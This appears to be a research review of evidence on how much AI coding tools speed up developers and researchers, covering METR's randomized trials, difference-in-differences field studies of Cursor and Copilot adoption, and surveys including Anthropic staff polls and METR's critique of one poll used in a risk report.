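After an average of about twenty hours each of work with AI allowed, the developers had lowered their estimate of the time AI saved them only from 24% to 20%. A 20% saving would mean working at 1.25 times their speed without AI, but the measured figure was 0.84, so they overestimated their speed with AI by about half. In a note on how it presented the trial, METR (2025) considers this gap better established than the slowdown and more likely to recur elsewhere. The confidence interval for the measured effect comes close to zero but stays far from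 a 20% saving. METR considered making the overestimate its headline, but chose the slowdown because it was a real measured effect that deserved a clear statement.

The developers' forecasts correlated with how long tasks actually took, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. The developers also had some sense of which tasks AI would help with most, but they expected it to save time on some tasks where it slowed them down. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected to save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown grew as their expectations fell.

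McKenzie suggested that developers misjudge the saving because they lose track of time when absorbed in a problem. Becker found the error more surprising, because the participants had written down a forecast for every task and then logged how long it took. The final survey may have added some error, since participants had to give one overall figure, in some cases weeks after their last task.

Some people have proposed tracking how much AI research is accelerating by asking researchers how much AI speeds them up. Becker told McKenzie that the trial is a reason to trust such answers less, but he did not say that they are always too high. The freelancers in the 2022 Copilot trial underestimated their speedup, so a modeler cannot correct a survey by dividing every answer by 1.5.

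## METR's repeat of the trial and the loss of a comparison group

METR began a second trial in August 2025, two months after the first had ended, to measure how the effect of AI tools was changing. By then more open-source developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, but warned that they are an unreliable guide to the tools' current effect on productivity. This is mainly because the trial compares work done with AI to work done without it, and many developers no longer want to work without it.

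### Results from 57 developers

Ten of the original sixteen developers took part again, and METR recruited 47 others. The 57 developers had a median of ten years' experience and worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories, each holding the code of one project. METR assigned tasks at random, as in the first trial, but cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed |
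|---|---|---|---|
| Original sixteen, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Ten returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both new intervals include zero effect. The evidence of a change since the first trial is somewhat stronger. AI multiplied the returning developers' speed by about 1.19, compared with 0.82 for the original group, a ratio of about 1.45. Treating the two trials as independent gives a range of roughly 1.05 to 2 for that ratio, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Better tools are the obvious explanation, but pay had also fallen, six of the original developers did not return, and the ten who did had months more practice.

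The new recruits worked on more varied projects, including smaller, newer and less mature ones. If the size and strict standards of the original projects caused the 2025 slowdown, AI should have helped the new recruits more than the returning developers. The estimates suggest it helped them less, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It bases this on conversations with participants, and calls its own data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the new data suggest recent models cause "material acceleration". The two intervals can't support that claim by themselves, so the case for it depends on the direction of the biases.

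### Developers who stayed away

A larger share of developers than in the first trial told METR that they would not want to do half their work without AI, even when paid to work on tasks they chose themselves. One participant compared doing too much by hand to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

The developers who refuse are the ones who expect the most from AI, so METR concludes that its estimates are probably too low. That conclusion holds if the developers who expect the largest gains really do gain more than their colleagues, even if they all overestimate the benefit, as developers in the first trial did by a wide margin. If optimism about AI were unrelated to its actual benefit, losing the optimists would make the trial smaller without biasing the estimate.

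The lower pay probably made this worse, because $50 is less compensation than $150 for giving up a favorite tool. It may also have changed the pool in ways unrelated to AI, for example by discouraging people with well-paid alternatives. The direction of that effect is unknown. METR considers pay the smaller cause of the increase in selection, but the trial cannot separate the effects of pay and tools because both changed together.

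### Tasks that developers kept back

Of the developers who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they did not submit some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

This can matter a lot. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 5 hours each by hand and 4.8 hours with AI, a saving of 4%. The other two take 20 hours each by hand and 2 hours with AI.

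| Tasks submitted | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Saving in total hours | Average proportional saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 80 | 42.4 | 47% | 39% |
| Nine, with one AI-suited task withheld | 60 | 40.4 | 33% | 25% |
| Eight, with both withheld | 40 | 38.4 | 4% | 4% |

The last column averages in logarithms, as METR's regression does. By either measure, withholding two tasks out of ten shrinks a large effect to one that a trial could barely detect, even though the random assignment works perfectly. A larger trial would only narrow the interval around 4%.

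METR believes the bias is limited because selection affects a minority of developers and tasks. In the example, though, withholding one task in five hides nearly all of the effect, because those tasks are so unlike the rest. Losing a small group of developers can also distort the result if they differ enough from the others. METR is probably missing the most active users of AI, and staff at an AI company may be more like those users than like the developers who stayed.

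Whether a missing task biases the result also depends on what is being measured. If the developer would have spent those 20 hours on the task before AI existed, leaving it out misses part of the uplift on old tasks. If nobody would ever have done the task by hand, it doesn't belong in that average. Some developers told METR that they now attempt different types of task because agents are good at them, so the withheld work probably included both kinds.

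### Unfinished tasks and overlapping hours

A developer who withholds a task does so before the random assignment, so the comparison among the remaining tasks is still fair. If a developer abandons a task after the assignment, the AI-allowed and AI-forbidden groups can end up with different kinds of tasks. Some participants were less likely to complete a task if METR had forbidden AI for it, and one completed none of the AI-forbidden tasks.

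An unfinished task has no completion time to compare. If developers gave up mainly on tasks that were going slowly without AI, the completed AI-forbidden tasks make unaided work look faster than it is, which again understates the benefit of AI. Adjusting for the developers' forecasts would not fix this, because forecasts include only the difficulty that developers expected. If they gave up for reasons unrelated to difficulty, the result would be less precise but still unbiased.

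Agents also make time harder to measure, because a developer can work on something unrelated while an agent runs. Suppose two tasks would each take three hours by hand, and a developer uses agents to finish both in the same three hours. Logging three hours for each gives a time ratio of 1, or no effect, although the developer did six hours' worth of work in three. A developer who instead logs only the minutes spent writing prompts, and forgets the time spent checking output or getting back into the task after each interruption, will make AI look better than it is.

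METR judged this problem less severe than selection. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* supports that ranking. It analyzed Claude Code usage data and found that users run only one or two agents most of the time. For those who run more, researchers can instead estimate active time from session records. METR's *Coding Agent Transcript Analysis Pipeline* does this and adjusts for overlapping sessions. When METR (2026) tried the method on some of its own staff, the results suggested that running more agents at once may raise the estimated time saving.

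### How much the effect varied

METR released the data from both trials. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blog post by TFD (2026), examines how much the effect of AI differed between tasks and between developers in the second trial. If the effect hardly varied, losing some tasks and developers would matter little.

With all developers pooled, TFD estimated that AI cut task time by 6%. The estimated reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted, before random assignment, that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on other tasks. In a separate model that allowed the effect to differ between developers, the estimated saving was 7% on average and 25% for the developer who gained most.

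The split between tasks weakly supports METR's argument that withheld tasks would have shown larger savings. TFD did not calculate the uncertainty of these estimates, and it chose the one-hour threshold after trying others because it produced a larger difference.

TFD also roughly adjusted for the missing work by assuming that half of all tasks and developers had dropped out and that the missing ones resembled the high end of those observed.

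1. The gap between the two kinds of task is 7 percentage points, so the missing tasks would show a saving of about 13% (6 + 7). Averaged with the observed 6%, that gives 9.5%.
2. The same step applied to the developer with the largest gain turns 25% into 28.5%.
3. The average of 9.5% and 28.5% is 19%. TFD reports 20%, presumably from unrounded figures.

A 20% time saving is a 1.25x speedup. TFD deliberately uses assumptions that favor a large effect and does not offer the figure as a best guess. Some of these assumptions are generous. For example, METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld some tasks, and the share of tasks they withheld could be far smaller.

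But the true effect could also exceed 20%, because the method assumes that the missing tasks resemble ones in the data. The developer who avoided tasks with an expected tenfold saving was describing a saving far outside the range in the data. In the invented example above, all eight submitted tasks show the same 4% saving, so TFD's task adjustment would leave the estimate at 4% when the true saving was 47%.

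### Other ways to run the experiment

METR listed six directions for further work. Four are different ways of studying people who use the tools, and the other two do not require a trial of people at work. METR has since surveyed technical workers, asking separately about value and speed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) continues METR's tests of what AI can do.

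| Design | Problem it reduces | Problem it creates or leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | Developers may put up with a brief ban on AI and follow the rules more closely | Higher cost per hour, and no evidence about long projects |
| Fixed tasks | Developers cannot keep back the work that suits AI best | The set task may not resemble their real work |
| Randomizing people instead of tasks | Developers no longer choose each task knowing that a coin flip may forbid AI for it | More people refuse to join, and estimates are less precise |
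| Observation of ordinary work | Nobody has to give up AI | Users may differ from non-users in other ways |

Randomly assigning each person to work either with or without AI makes the estimate less precise, because differences in skill between people add noise. METR avoided this by having each developer work both ways, which helps explain why its first trial produced a narrower confidence interval with 16 people than Google's 2024 trial did with 96.

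METR's later pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave participants eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model). METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the more capable Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

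Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. But the 1.8x measures only the advantage of one model over another. METR could repeat the comparison with each new model and multiply the results to track progress from Opus 4.6 onward, but it would still not know how much faster people worked with Opus 4.6 than without AI. That matters less for the feedback model of Cunningham and colleagues, because a comparison between successive models is closer to the input it requires than a comparison with no AI. A speedup on one optimization task is still very different from a gain in research effort, and *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) raises the general objection that assigned tasks don't show whether developers get more of their actual work done.

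In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) also avoided a complete ban on AI, partly because participants often break such bans. They had 54 computer science students build a small web game. One group used an agent that edited their code, and the other used a chatbot that would only explain syntax and give generic snippets of up to five lines. The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. They then did much worse on questions about their own code, and most of their advantage disappeared when everyone had to extend the game using only the chatbot. A trial that measured only the work up to a first working version would include the early gain but not these later effects.

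Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial that randomized people, though not software engineers. Researchers recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of Claude Code. Over six months, this group started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a paper, which may partly explain the second result.

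Recruiting people who don't yet use agents means nobody has to give one up, but it also excludes enthusiasts by design, so the trial repeats METR's problem in a different form. The control group was also free to use AI. Among those given Claude Code, 42% used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group, and the gap was 9 points for data cleaning and 11 for robustness checks. The 14% is therefore the effect of offering the tool, and the effect of using it could be considerably larger. Such trials are also getting harder to run because there are fewer non-users to recruit. Among the quantitative social scientists Anthropic surveyed, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% in March 2026 to 40% in October.

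Observational studies avoid the recruitment problem, but they need another way to estimate what would have happened without AI. Epoch AI, in its analysis of the engineers who build OpenAI's Codex, treats the time saved as an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, instead compare 718 companies that adopted AI tools at different times or not at all. They assume that, without the tools, early adopters' output would have followed a similar path to everyone else's. After companies adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, but the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12% in the work they completed.

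## Field studies of coding agents in companies and open-source projects

Field studies can run long enough to show whether extra code causes problems later. Most use difference-in-differences to estimate what adopters would have produced without coding agents.

### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a company adopts a coding agent while a similar company does not.

| | Merged pull requests per week, before | After | Growth |
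|---|---|---|---|
| Company that adopts | 200 | 300 | 1.5x |
| Company that does not | 100 | 120 | 1.2x |

A before-and-after comparison at the adopter gives an effect of 50%, which includes any growth that would have happened without the agent. Comparing the two companies after adoption gives 150%, but most of that gap existed before adoption. Difference-in-differences compares the two companies' growth. The adopter grew by a factor of 1.5 and the other company by 1.2, so the estimated effect is 1.5/1.2 = 1.25, or 25%.

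Applying the same method to raw counts gives a different estimate. The second company added 20 pull requests a week, so the adopter would be expected to reach 220 without the agent, and its actual 300 is 36% higher. The choice between raw counts and proportional changes matters whenever the groups start at different levels. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), a study of open-source projects, uses the proportional version by taking logarithms of every outcome.

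The method assumes that both companies would have grown at the same rate without the agent. A permanent difference in productivity between them cancels out, but a difference in growth biases the estimate. If the adopter would have grown by 35% anyway, perhaps because it was launching a product, the true effect is a ratio of 1.5/1.35, or an increase of about 11%. Researchers can check whether the groups grew at the same rate before adoption, but not whether they would have continued to.

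Early adopters of coding agents differ from their colleagues. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, tracked which Microsoft engineers tried Copilot CLI, an agent that developers run by typing commands. Engineers who had been opening at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying it than those who had opened none. Colleagues' use mattered more, with odds 216% higher if over a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager already used the tool than if none did.

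Anthropic's trial with social scientists suggests that a simple comparison of users and non-users can be quite misleading. Researchers who had chosen to use coding agents produced more research than those who had not, and an automated grader rated their work higher. But giving agents to randomly selected researchers did not lead them to produce more papers. Those who chose to use agents may have already been more productive, though some had also had more time to learn the tools.

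### Merged code in companies

Cursor released its agent in November 2024 and made it the default in February 2025. Suproteem Sarkar (2025), of the University of Chicago, used this change to compare 24 organizations that already had Cursor with eight that did not. Schulz, who is Cursor's president and therefore an interested party, summarizes the study in *The productivity impact of coding agents* and reports that merged pull requests rose by 39% relative to the comparison group. The average number of lines and files per pull request did not change significantly, which is some evidence that developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

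Cursor chose the date of the change, so companies could not time it to coincide with a busy period. The study's weak point is its comparison group of eight companies. The study had usage data from 1,000 organizations, but the 39% estimate comes from 32, and a hiring freeze at one of the eight could shift it noticeably. Companies that chose Cursor early may also have been growing faster. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) reports that adopters' weekly merges rose by more than a quarter. If that figure is the adopters' own increase, not their increase relative to the comparison group, merges at the other companies probably fell, and that fall accounts for part of the 39%.

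Murphy-Hill and colleagues had far more data from a single company. They compared engineers who used Copilot CLI or Claude Code during the week of January 5, 2026, with a sample who never used either. They fitted a statistical model to 461 days of earlier records to estimate how the adopters' output moved with that of ten groups of non-users. They used the model to predict what the adopters would have produced without the tools over the next 115 days. The adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

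To test the method, the researchers pretended that the rollout had happened in October 2025, and correctly found almost no effect (−1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to 8.6%). This makes a long-standing difference in growth less likely. The test cannot rule out the effect of something else that happened to adopters in January, such as a new project that led them to try an agent. People who had not used either tool by the end of April may also be an unusual comparison group, because the company was encouraging AI use. All three authors work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

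They also compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more in weeks when they used one on five or more days. Part of this difference is probably because engineers with a lot of code to write have more reason to open a coding tool. An earlier Microsoft study by Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill partly addresses this by adjusting for time spent coding. Engineering Enablement's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI* reports that the 16,223 developers in the Microsoft study completed about 40% more pull requests per coding hour in their heaviest weeks of Copilot use. The association was strongest for changes to seven or more files, so it does not come mainly from tiny pull requests. Easier work in those weeks could still explain some of it.

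Experience has no consistent effect on the gain. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that, in Sarkar's data, developers with an extra 6.6 years of work experience accepted the agent's code at a 6% higher rate. Less experienced developers were more likely to accept autocomplete suggestions. But acceptance rates don't measure how much work gets finished, and at Microsoft pull requests rose more for junior engineers than for mid-level ones. About a quarter of the agent's users in Sarkar's data were not software engineers, and designers accepted its code 14% more often than engineers did.

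### A gain that faded in open-source projects

He et al. found a much shorter-lived effect. They searched GitHub for projects containing a Cursor configuration file, which gives the AI standing instructions, and treated the date of the first such file as the date of adoption. They compared 806 of these projects, most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 that never added one. They picked comparison projects with the same main programming language and a similar estimated chance of adopting Cursor, based largely on their recent activity.

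In the first month, adopting projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. Commits rose by 55% in the first month and 15% in the second. After two months, neither measure was significantly above the comparison group. Averaged over all the months after adoption, lines rose by 29% (95% interval 4% to 58%) and commits by 3% (−6% to 12%), with intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

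He and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the surge produced code that was harder to work with. Their measure of complexity, which estimates how difficult a program is to understand, rose by 42%. To test whether this slowed projects down, they modeled the effect of one month's complexity on the next month's output. The model's coefficient, −0.718 in logarithms, implies that doubling complexity cuts the lines added by 39%. (The paper gives 64.5%, but that is the increase in lines added from halving complexity.) A 42% rise would then cut lines added by about 22%, which is far too little to cancel a threefold surge.

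The other explanation is that people tried Cursor and stopped using it. A configuration file shows only that somebody tried Cursor, and half of the adopting projects had three contributors or fewer. The gain in output persisted in months when developers were still editing the file. This fits with many projects having given up on Cursor, although people may also edit such files more in busy months.

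At Microsoft the gain lasted longer. It was 29% in February 2026 and 20% in March and April, but the intervals overlap so much that the drop could be noise. The four months of data rule out a disappearance as rapid as the one He and colleagues observed, but not a slower decline. Murphy-Hill and colleagues point to newer tools and to having followed the same engineers throughout as possible reasons for the difference. Company engineers may also be less free than open-source volunteers to abandon a tool.

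*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) used a similar method to study newer agents that submit whole pull requests to open-source projects. Murphy-Hill and colleagues list it among the studies in which a large initial gain faded after a few months.

### From merged code to finished software

Merged code is still an intermediate product. Chen and Stratton followed companies' work from the first lines of code until a task was complete in the project tracker. After companies adopted agents, commits rose by 20% and pull requests by 23%, but completed tasks did not rise significantly. To check whether teams had taken on bigger tasks, the researchers trained a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer. The average predicted length did not change.

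Staff cuts could also hide a productivity gain, because fewer engineers might be completing the same amount of work. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment, but their estimates rule out only falls of more than 13.8% in the number of engineers. Their figures also cover whole companies, including people who never opened the agent, so they should be lower than the effect on an active user.

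Demirer and colleagues found that gains also shrink between writing code and releasing software among individual developers. Using a matched comparison of GitHub users, they estimated that autocomplete raised releases by 10%, while interactive agents such as Claude Code raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Matching each adopter with a similar user from a year earlier avoids comparing them with people who secretly use AI, but developers may adopt an agent just as they start a new project. They matched people on their activity over the previous twelve weeks, and ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a check.

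| Study | Lines of code | Pull requests | Finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar, Cursor's agent in companies | | +39% | |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues, command-line agents at Microsoft | | +24% | |
| He and colleagues, Cursor in open-source projects | +29% | | |
| Chen and Stratton, agents at 718 companies | +30% | +23% | No significant change, at most +12% |
| Demirer and colleagues, interactive agents on GitHub | +741% | +65% | +20% |

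Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which makes the two strong complements. In the general production function with equal weights, that elasticity gives a ceiling of 2^(1/3), or 1.26x, so even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 26% if the people there worked as before. The estimate reflects recent working practices, and the ceiling would rise if AI took over more of the reviewing and releasing.

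Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new applications since mid-2025 across four online marketplaces, including Apple's App Store, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not increase in any of them. The extra applications may be of poor quality, or users may need longer to find them.

### Reviewing, defects and upkeep

If agents create work for other people, the productivity gain of the developer using them overstates the overall gain. Chen and Stratton found that after companies adopted agents, code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. They conclude that reviewing became a bottleneck.

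Extra review time may cause delays even if it adds few hours overall. In a hypothetical team of 50 engineers, each merges two pull requests a week, and each request takes a colleague an hour to review. If agents raise the number of requests by 23% and each review takes 20% longer (an invented figure), weekly review time grows from 100 hours to 148. The extra 48 hours are only 2.4% of the team's 2,000 weekly working hours. But if five senior engineers do all the reviewing, each one's load goes from 20 hours a week to almost 30, and finished code waits for review.

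*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 open-source repositories before and after agents arrived. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more lenient. Reviews changed in the same way among 228 developers in repositories without visible agent activity, so agents in a project are probably not the direct cause. Developers working with agents tested somewhat more, and their pull request descriptions grew 77% longer. However, an agent can write those descriptions, so their length is weak evidence of greater care.

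The evidence on defects is less worrying but incomplete. Sarkar found no significant change over six months in how often companies reverted (undid) merged code, and the rate of bug fixes fell slightly. However, teams usually revert code because it visibly breaks something, and rarely because it will be hard to modify later.

He and colleagues looked for this second kind of problem with software that scans code for likely faults. Its warnings rose by 30% after projects adopted Cursor, and unlike the gain in output, the increase persisted. Much of the increase appears to come from having more code. Once the researchers accounted for changes in project size and output over time, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still 9% higher. AI-written code in these projects was therefore somewhat harder to understand than its volume alone would explain. It is not yet known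 whether that matters as much when another AI system maintains the code.

The loss of quality may also depend on how a project uses its agents. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) reexamined 509 of the projects studied by Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, and found that quality fell less in the 273 that kept written instructions for AI alongside their code. Those projects were also far more popular and active than the other 236. They may simply have had better engineering practices, with the instructions being one sign of them.

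### Agreement with the randomized trials

METR's 2025 trial overlaps in period with He and colleagues' study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, and most of METR's developers used the same tool. METR's developers worked at 0.84x their normal speed, while He and colleagues estimate a 3% rise in commits, with a range from a small fall to a 12% rise. Both results are evidence against a large, lasting gain in open-source work. METR chose large, mature projects, while many of the Cursor adopters were small, so neither study closely represents the other's projects.

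Sarkar's 39% comes from roughly the same tool in the same months, so better models cannot explain why it is so much higher. The setting might explain it, if company developers kept using a tool that volunteers dropped. The difference in what was measured might also contribute. METR's participants listed their tasks before learning whether they could use AI, whereas a company's count of merged code can grow because people take on small jobs they used to skip. For example, one Microsoft engineer used an agent to split a huge test project into five files, which the engineer would never have attempted before. That has some value, but probably less than the work the engineer would have chosen first. The 39% estimate is also quite uncertain because there were only eight comparison companies.

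The figures for later tools look closer. In METR's repeat of the trial, the estimated speeds were 1.22x for returning developers and 1.04x for new recruits, though Becker and colleagues think these are probably too low. Microsoft's 24% increase is similar, but it measures what command-line agents added for engineers who already had Copilot's autocomplete, chat and an agent in their editors, whereas METR compared AI with no AI. Compounding it with the 27% increase from Microsoft's 2022 Copilot trial gives 1.57 times as many pull requests as without any AI. This estimate is crude because the interval around the 27% is very wide and the two figures describe different engineers.

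Like the field studies, the trial with social scientists found a gain in work started but not in work finished. Anthropic's researchers assigned access to AI at random, so selection cannot explain that gap. The similar pattern in the software studies is therefore less likely to be an artifact of who adopts AI.

Differences in measurement probably account for much of the remaining disagreement. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 measures of productivity or related outcomes in research on AI coding assistants, and a typical study uses five of them.

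*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, a newer trial listed in an economics trial registry, holds more of these differences fixed. The trial took place at an Indian IT services company and ended in August 2026. Employees spent one day on fourteen programming tasks in an application whose source code had never appeared online, and hidden tests graded their work. The researchers randomly assigned them to have no AI, GitHub Copilot with only Anthropic's small Haiku model, or Copilot with larger models as well. Because the work and grading were the same for everyone, the design can separate the effect of a better model from the effect of having AI at all. One day is too short to measure the reviewing and upkeep that reduce the gain in the field studies.

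## Surveys and usage logs as substitutes for trials

With surveys and usage logs, researchers don't need to find people willing to work without AI, because an estimate by the worker or by a language model replaces the comparison group. Both methods are easy enough to repeat with each new model, but any error in the estimate becomes an error in the result.

### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. On average they had programmed for 12 years and used coding agents for 7 months. METR recruited them through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's contacts, and paid about 70% of them.

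METR asked respondents one question about speed, which was how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. It asked three others about value, which it defined as whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable".

- How many months would the respondent have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of the respondent, with the "same skills, same knowledge" but no AI, would the team have to hire as a replacement?
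- What fraction of the value would the respondent have produced without AI?

The median answer for speed was 3x, and the medians for the value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x. METR had expected the speed estimates to be higher than the value estimates, because people use AI on time-consuming work of little value, and was surprised that the difference was not larger.

The value answers are also noticeably inconsistent. METR worded the first and third questions so that the answers would agree, since someone who would need two months to match last month's work should say that half its value would remain without AI. Instead, the median value uplift is 40% or 100% depending on the wording, so a modeler's input depends on which question they use.

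METR checked each person's answers for contradictions and impossible values, such as more experience with coding agents than with language models in general, and removed 10 of the original 359 respondents. Only about a third of respondents had no flagged answers. Most results hardly change if METR makes this filter stricter or looser, but the 3x median for speed can change.

METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent recalled an uplift of 1.3x in March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026 and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. METR notes that the recalled 1.3x is close to what the developers in its first trial believed at the time, but that trial measured a slowdown. The forecast will be easier to test, because METR wants to survey the same people again.

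### Low answers from METR staff and very high ones from others

People who used AI more, had more experience with it or worked at startups reported larger gains. METR's employees reported the smallest gains of any group it examined. They know about the trial in which developers misjudged AI's effect, and METR leans weakly toward the view that this knowledge made their answers more accurate. It also considers that they may have overcorrected, may do different work from other people, or may have fewer chances to switch to work where AI adds a lot of value. The survey cannot distinguish these explanations.

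METR also examined the seven respondents who gave at least two value answers of 10x or more. Two had published work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others made claims about what agents could do that METR doubted. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. The other two gave too little information to judge. METR could not confirm a tenfold gain in value for any of the seven. Their answers would raise an average but can barely affect the median of 349 respondents.

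As another check, METR asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools. The median answer for one month of access was equivalent to 29% of salary, which suggests that respondents consider the tools valuable. METR treats this as weak evidence. It had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate salaries from each person's employer and location, and some respondents offered more than their estimated pay. Employees' answers are also a poor measure of the tools' value, because most of the value of their extra output goes to their employer.

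METR recommends that AI companies run similar surveys and prioritize managers or productivity researchers over individual staff. Managers may compare people more soberly, but they also have to imagine how a month without AI would have gone.

### Anthropic's surveys of its staff

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, when its best models were Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it raised their productivity by 50% on average. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a productivity gain of 20%.

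Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered answers in bands, such as 40% to 60% "more done in the same time". The top band, which 14% of respondents chose, was anything over 100%, so a person working four times as fast would have ticked the same box as one working slightly more than twice as fast. Counting each of those respondents as a 300% gain instead of 100% would raise the overall average by 28 percentage points.

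The questionnaire first asked for the employee's name. Anthropic acknowledges that staff may have exaggerated the benefits of their employer's product, and that people with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to respond. Half of the answers came through posts in internal chat channels, and the rest through direct messages to 207 people, 31% of whom replied.

As partial confirmation, Anthropic cites a 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer per day when its engineering organization adopted Claude Code. This figure compares pull requests before and after adoption, so it is better evidence that there was a gain than of how large the gain was.

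Respondents also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it, including interactive dashboards, documentation, and experiments not worth running by hand. If Claude was involved in 59% of all work, this new work made up about 16% of the total (0.27 × 0.59). If total output was 1.5 times its old level, the new work equaled about 24% of the old output, or nearly half of the 50% gain. This calculation is rough because it treats shares of work as shares of output, but it suggests that the gain on work people would have done anyway was closer to 25% than to 50%.

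Anthropic compared its results with METR's 2025 trial and argued that its employees avoid using Claude for the kind of work on which AI slowed METR's developers, such as changes that depend on unwritten knowledge of a large codebase. It suggested that its staff had learned what to delegate, and that the trial had not accounted for this skill. But METR's developers could also choose to work without AI, and they misjudged when to do so. Anthropic's employees may well judge this better, but their own estimates are not enough to establish this. Some employees reported spending much more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to debug or clean up its code.

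Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports a poll of 16 employees. They estimated productivity gains of 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%, or about 2.5x. If only one person answered 700%, excluding that answer lowers the mean to about 115%, or 2.2x.

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model released to staff on February 24. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports a geometric mean productivity uplift of about 4x over having no AI. Redwood Research's Greenblatt objected that it was unclear what Anthropic meant by "productivity uplift", or how far the company endorsed the figure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later described the question more fully, reporting that the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output as without any AI, on the kinds of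 projects they would have worked on anyway. This wording is meant to exclude work that people took on only because AI made it easy, but respondents were still estimating the amount of their output and not its value.

| Date | Respondents | Model | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 1.5x (average) |
| Early 2026 | 16 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5x (mean) |
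| March 2026 | 130 | Claude Mythos Preview | About 4x (median and geometric mean) |

The models improved between surveys, so some of the increase is probably real. Its size is hard to interpret because Anthropic also changed the question, the respondents and the kind of average, and the first questionnaire did not allow an answer of 4x.

The March respondents also had at most five weeks of experience with Mythos Preview. In that period, Anthropic's staff claimed several times that the model had independently produced a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than first thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's idea. Early impressions of its effect on productivity may also have been too generous.

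### METR's criticism of the 16-person poll

Anthropic also used the Opus 4.6 poll to assess safety. It asked the 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic relied mainly on their answers to conclude that the model could not automate AI research.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds that the poll provides little evidence for that conclusion. The lowest probability employees could choose was "less than 50%", so an employee who thought there was a 45% chance would have given the same answer as one who thought it impossible. The introduction said Anthropic would use the poll to rule a higher safety level in or out, and the table containing the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect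 to see". METR thought this framing might encourage employees to understate what the model could do.

Five employees initially gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic messaged them directly to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR worried that following up only with these five could push answers in one direction, although the summaries it saw showed no sign of strong pressure. One of the five never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted this as a negative answer, according to METR's summary of the review.

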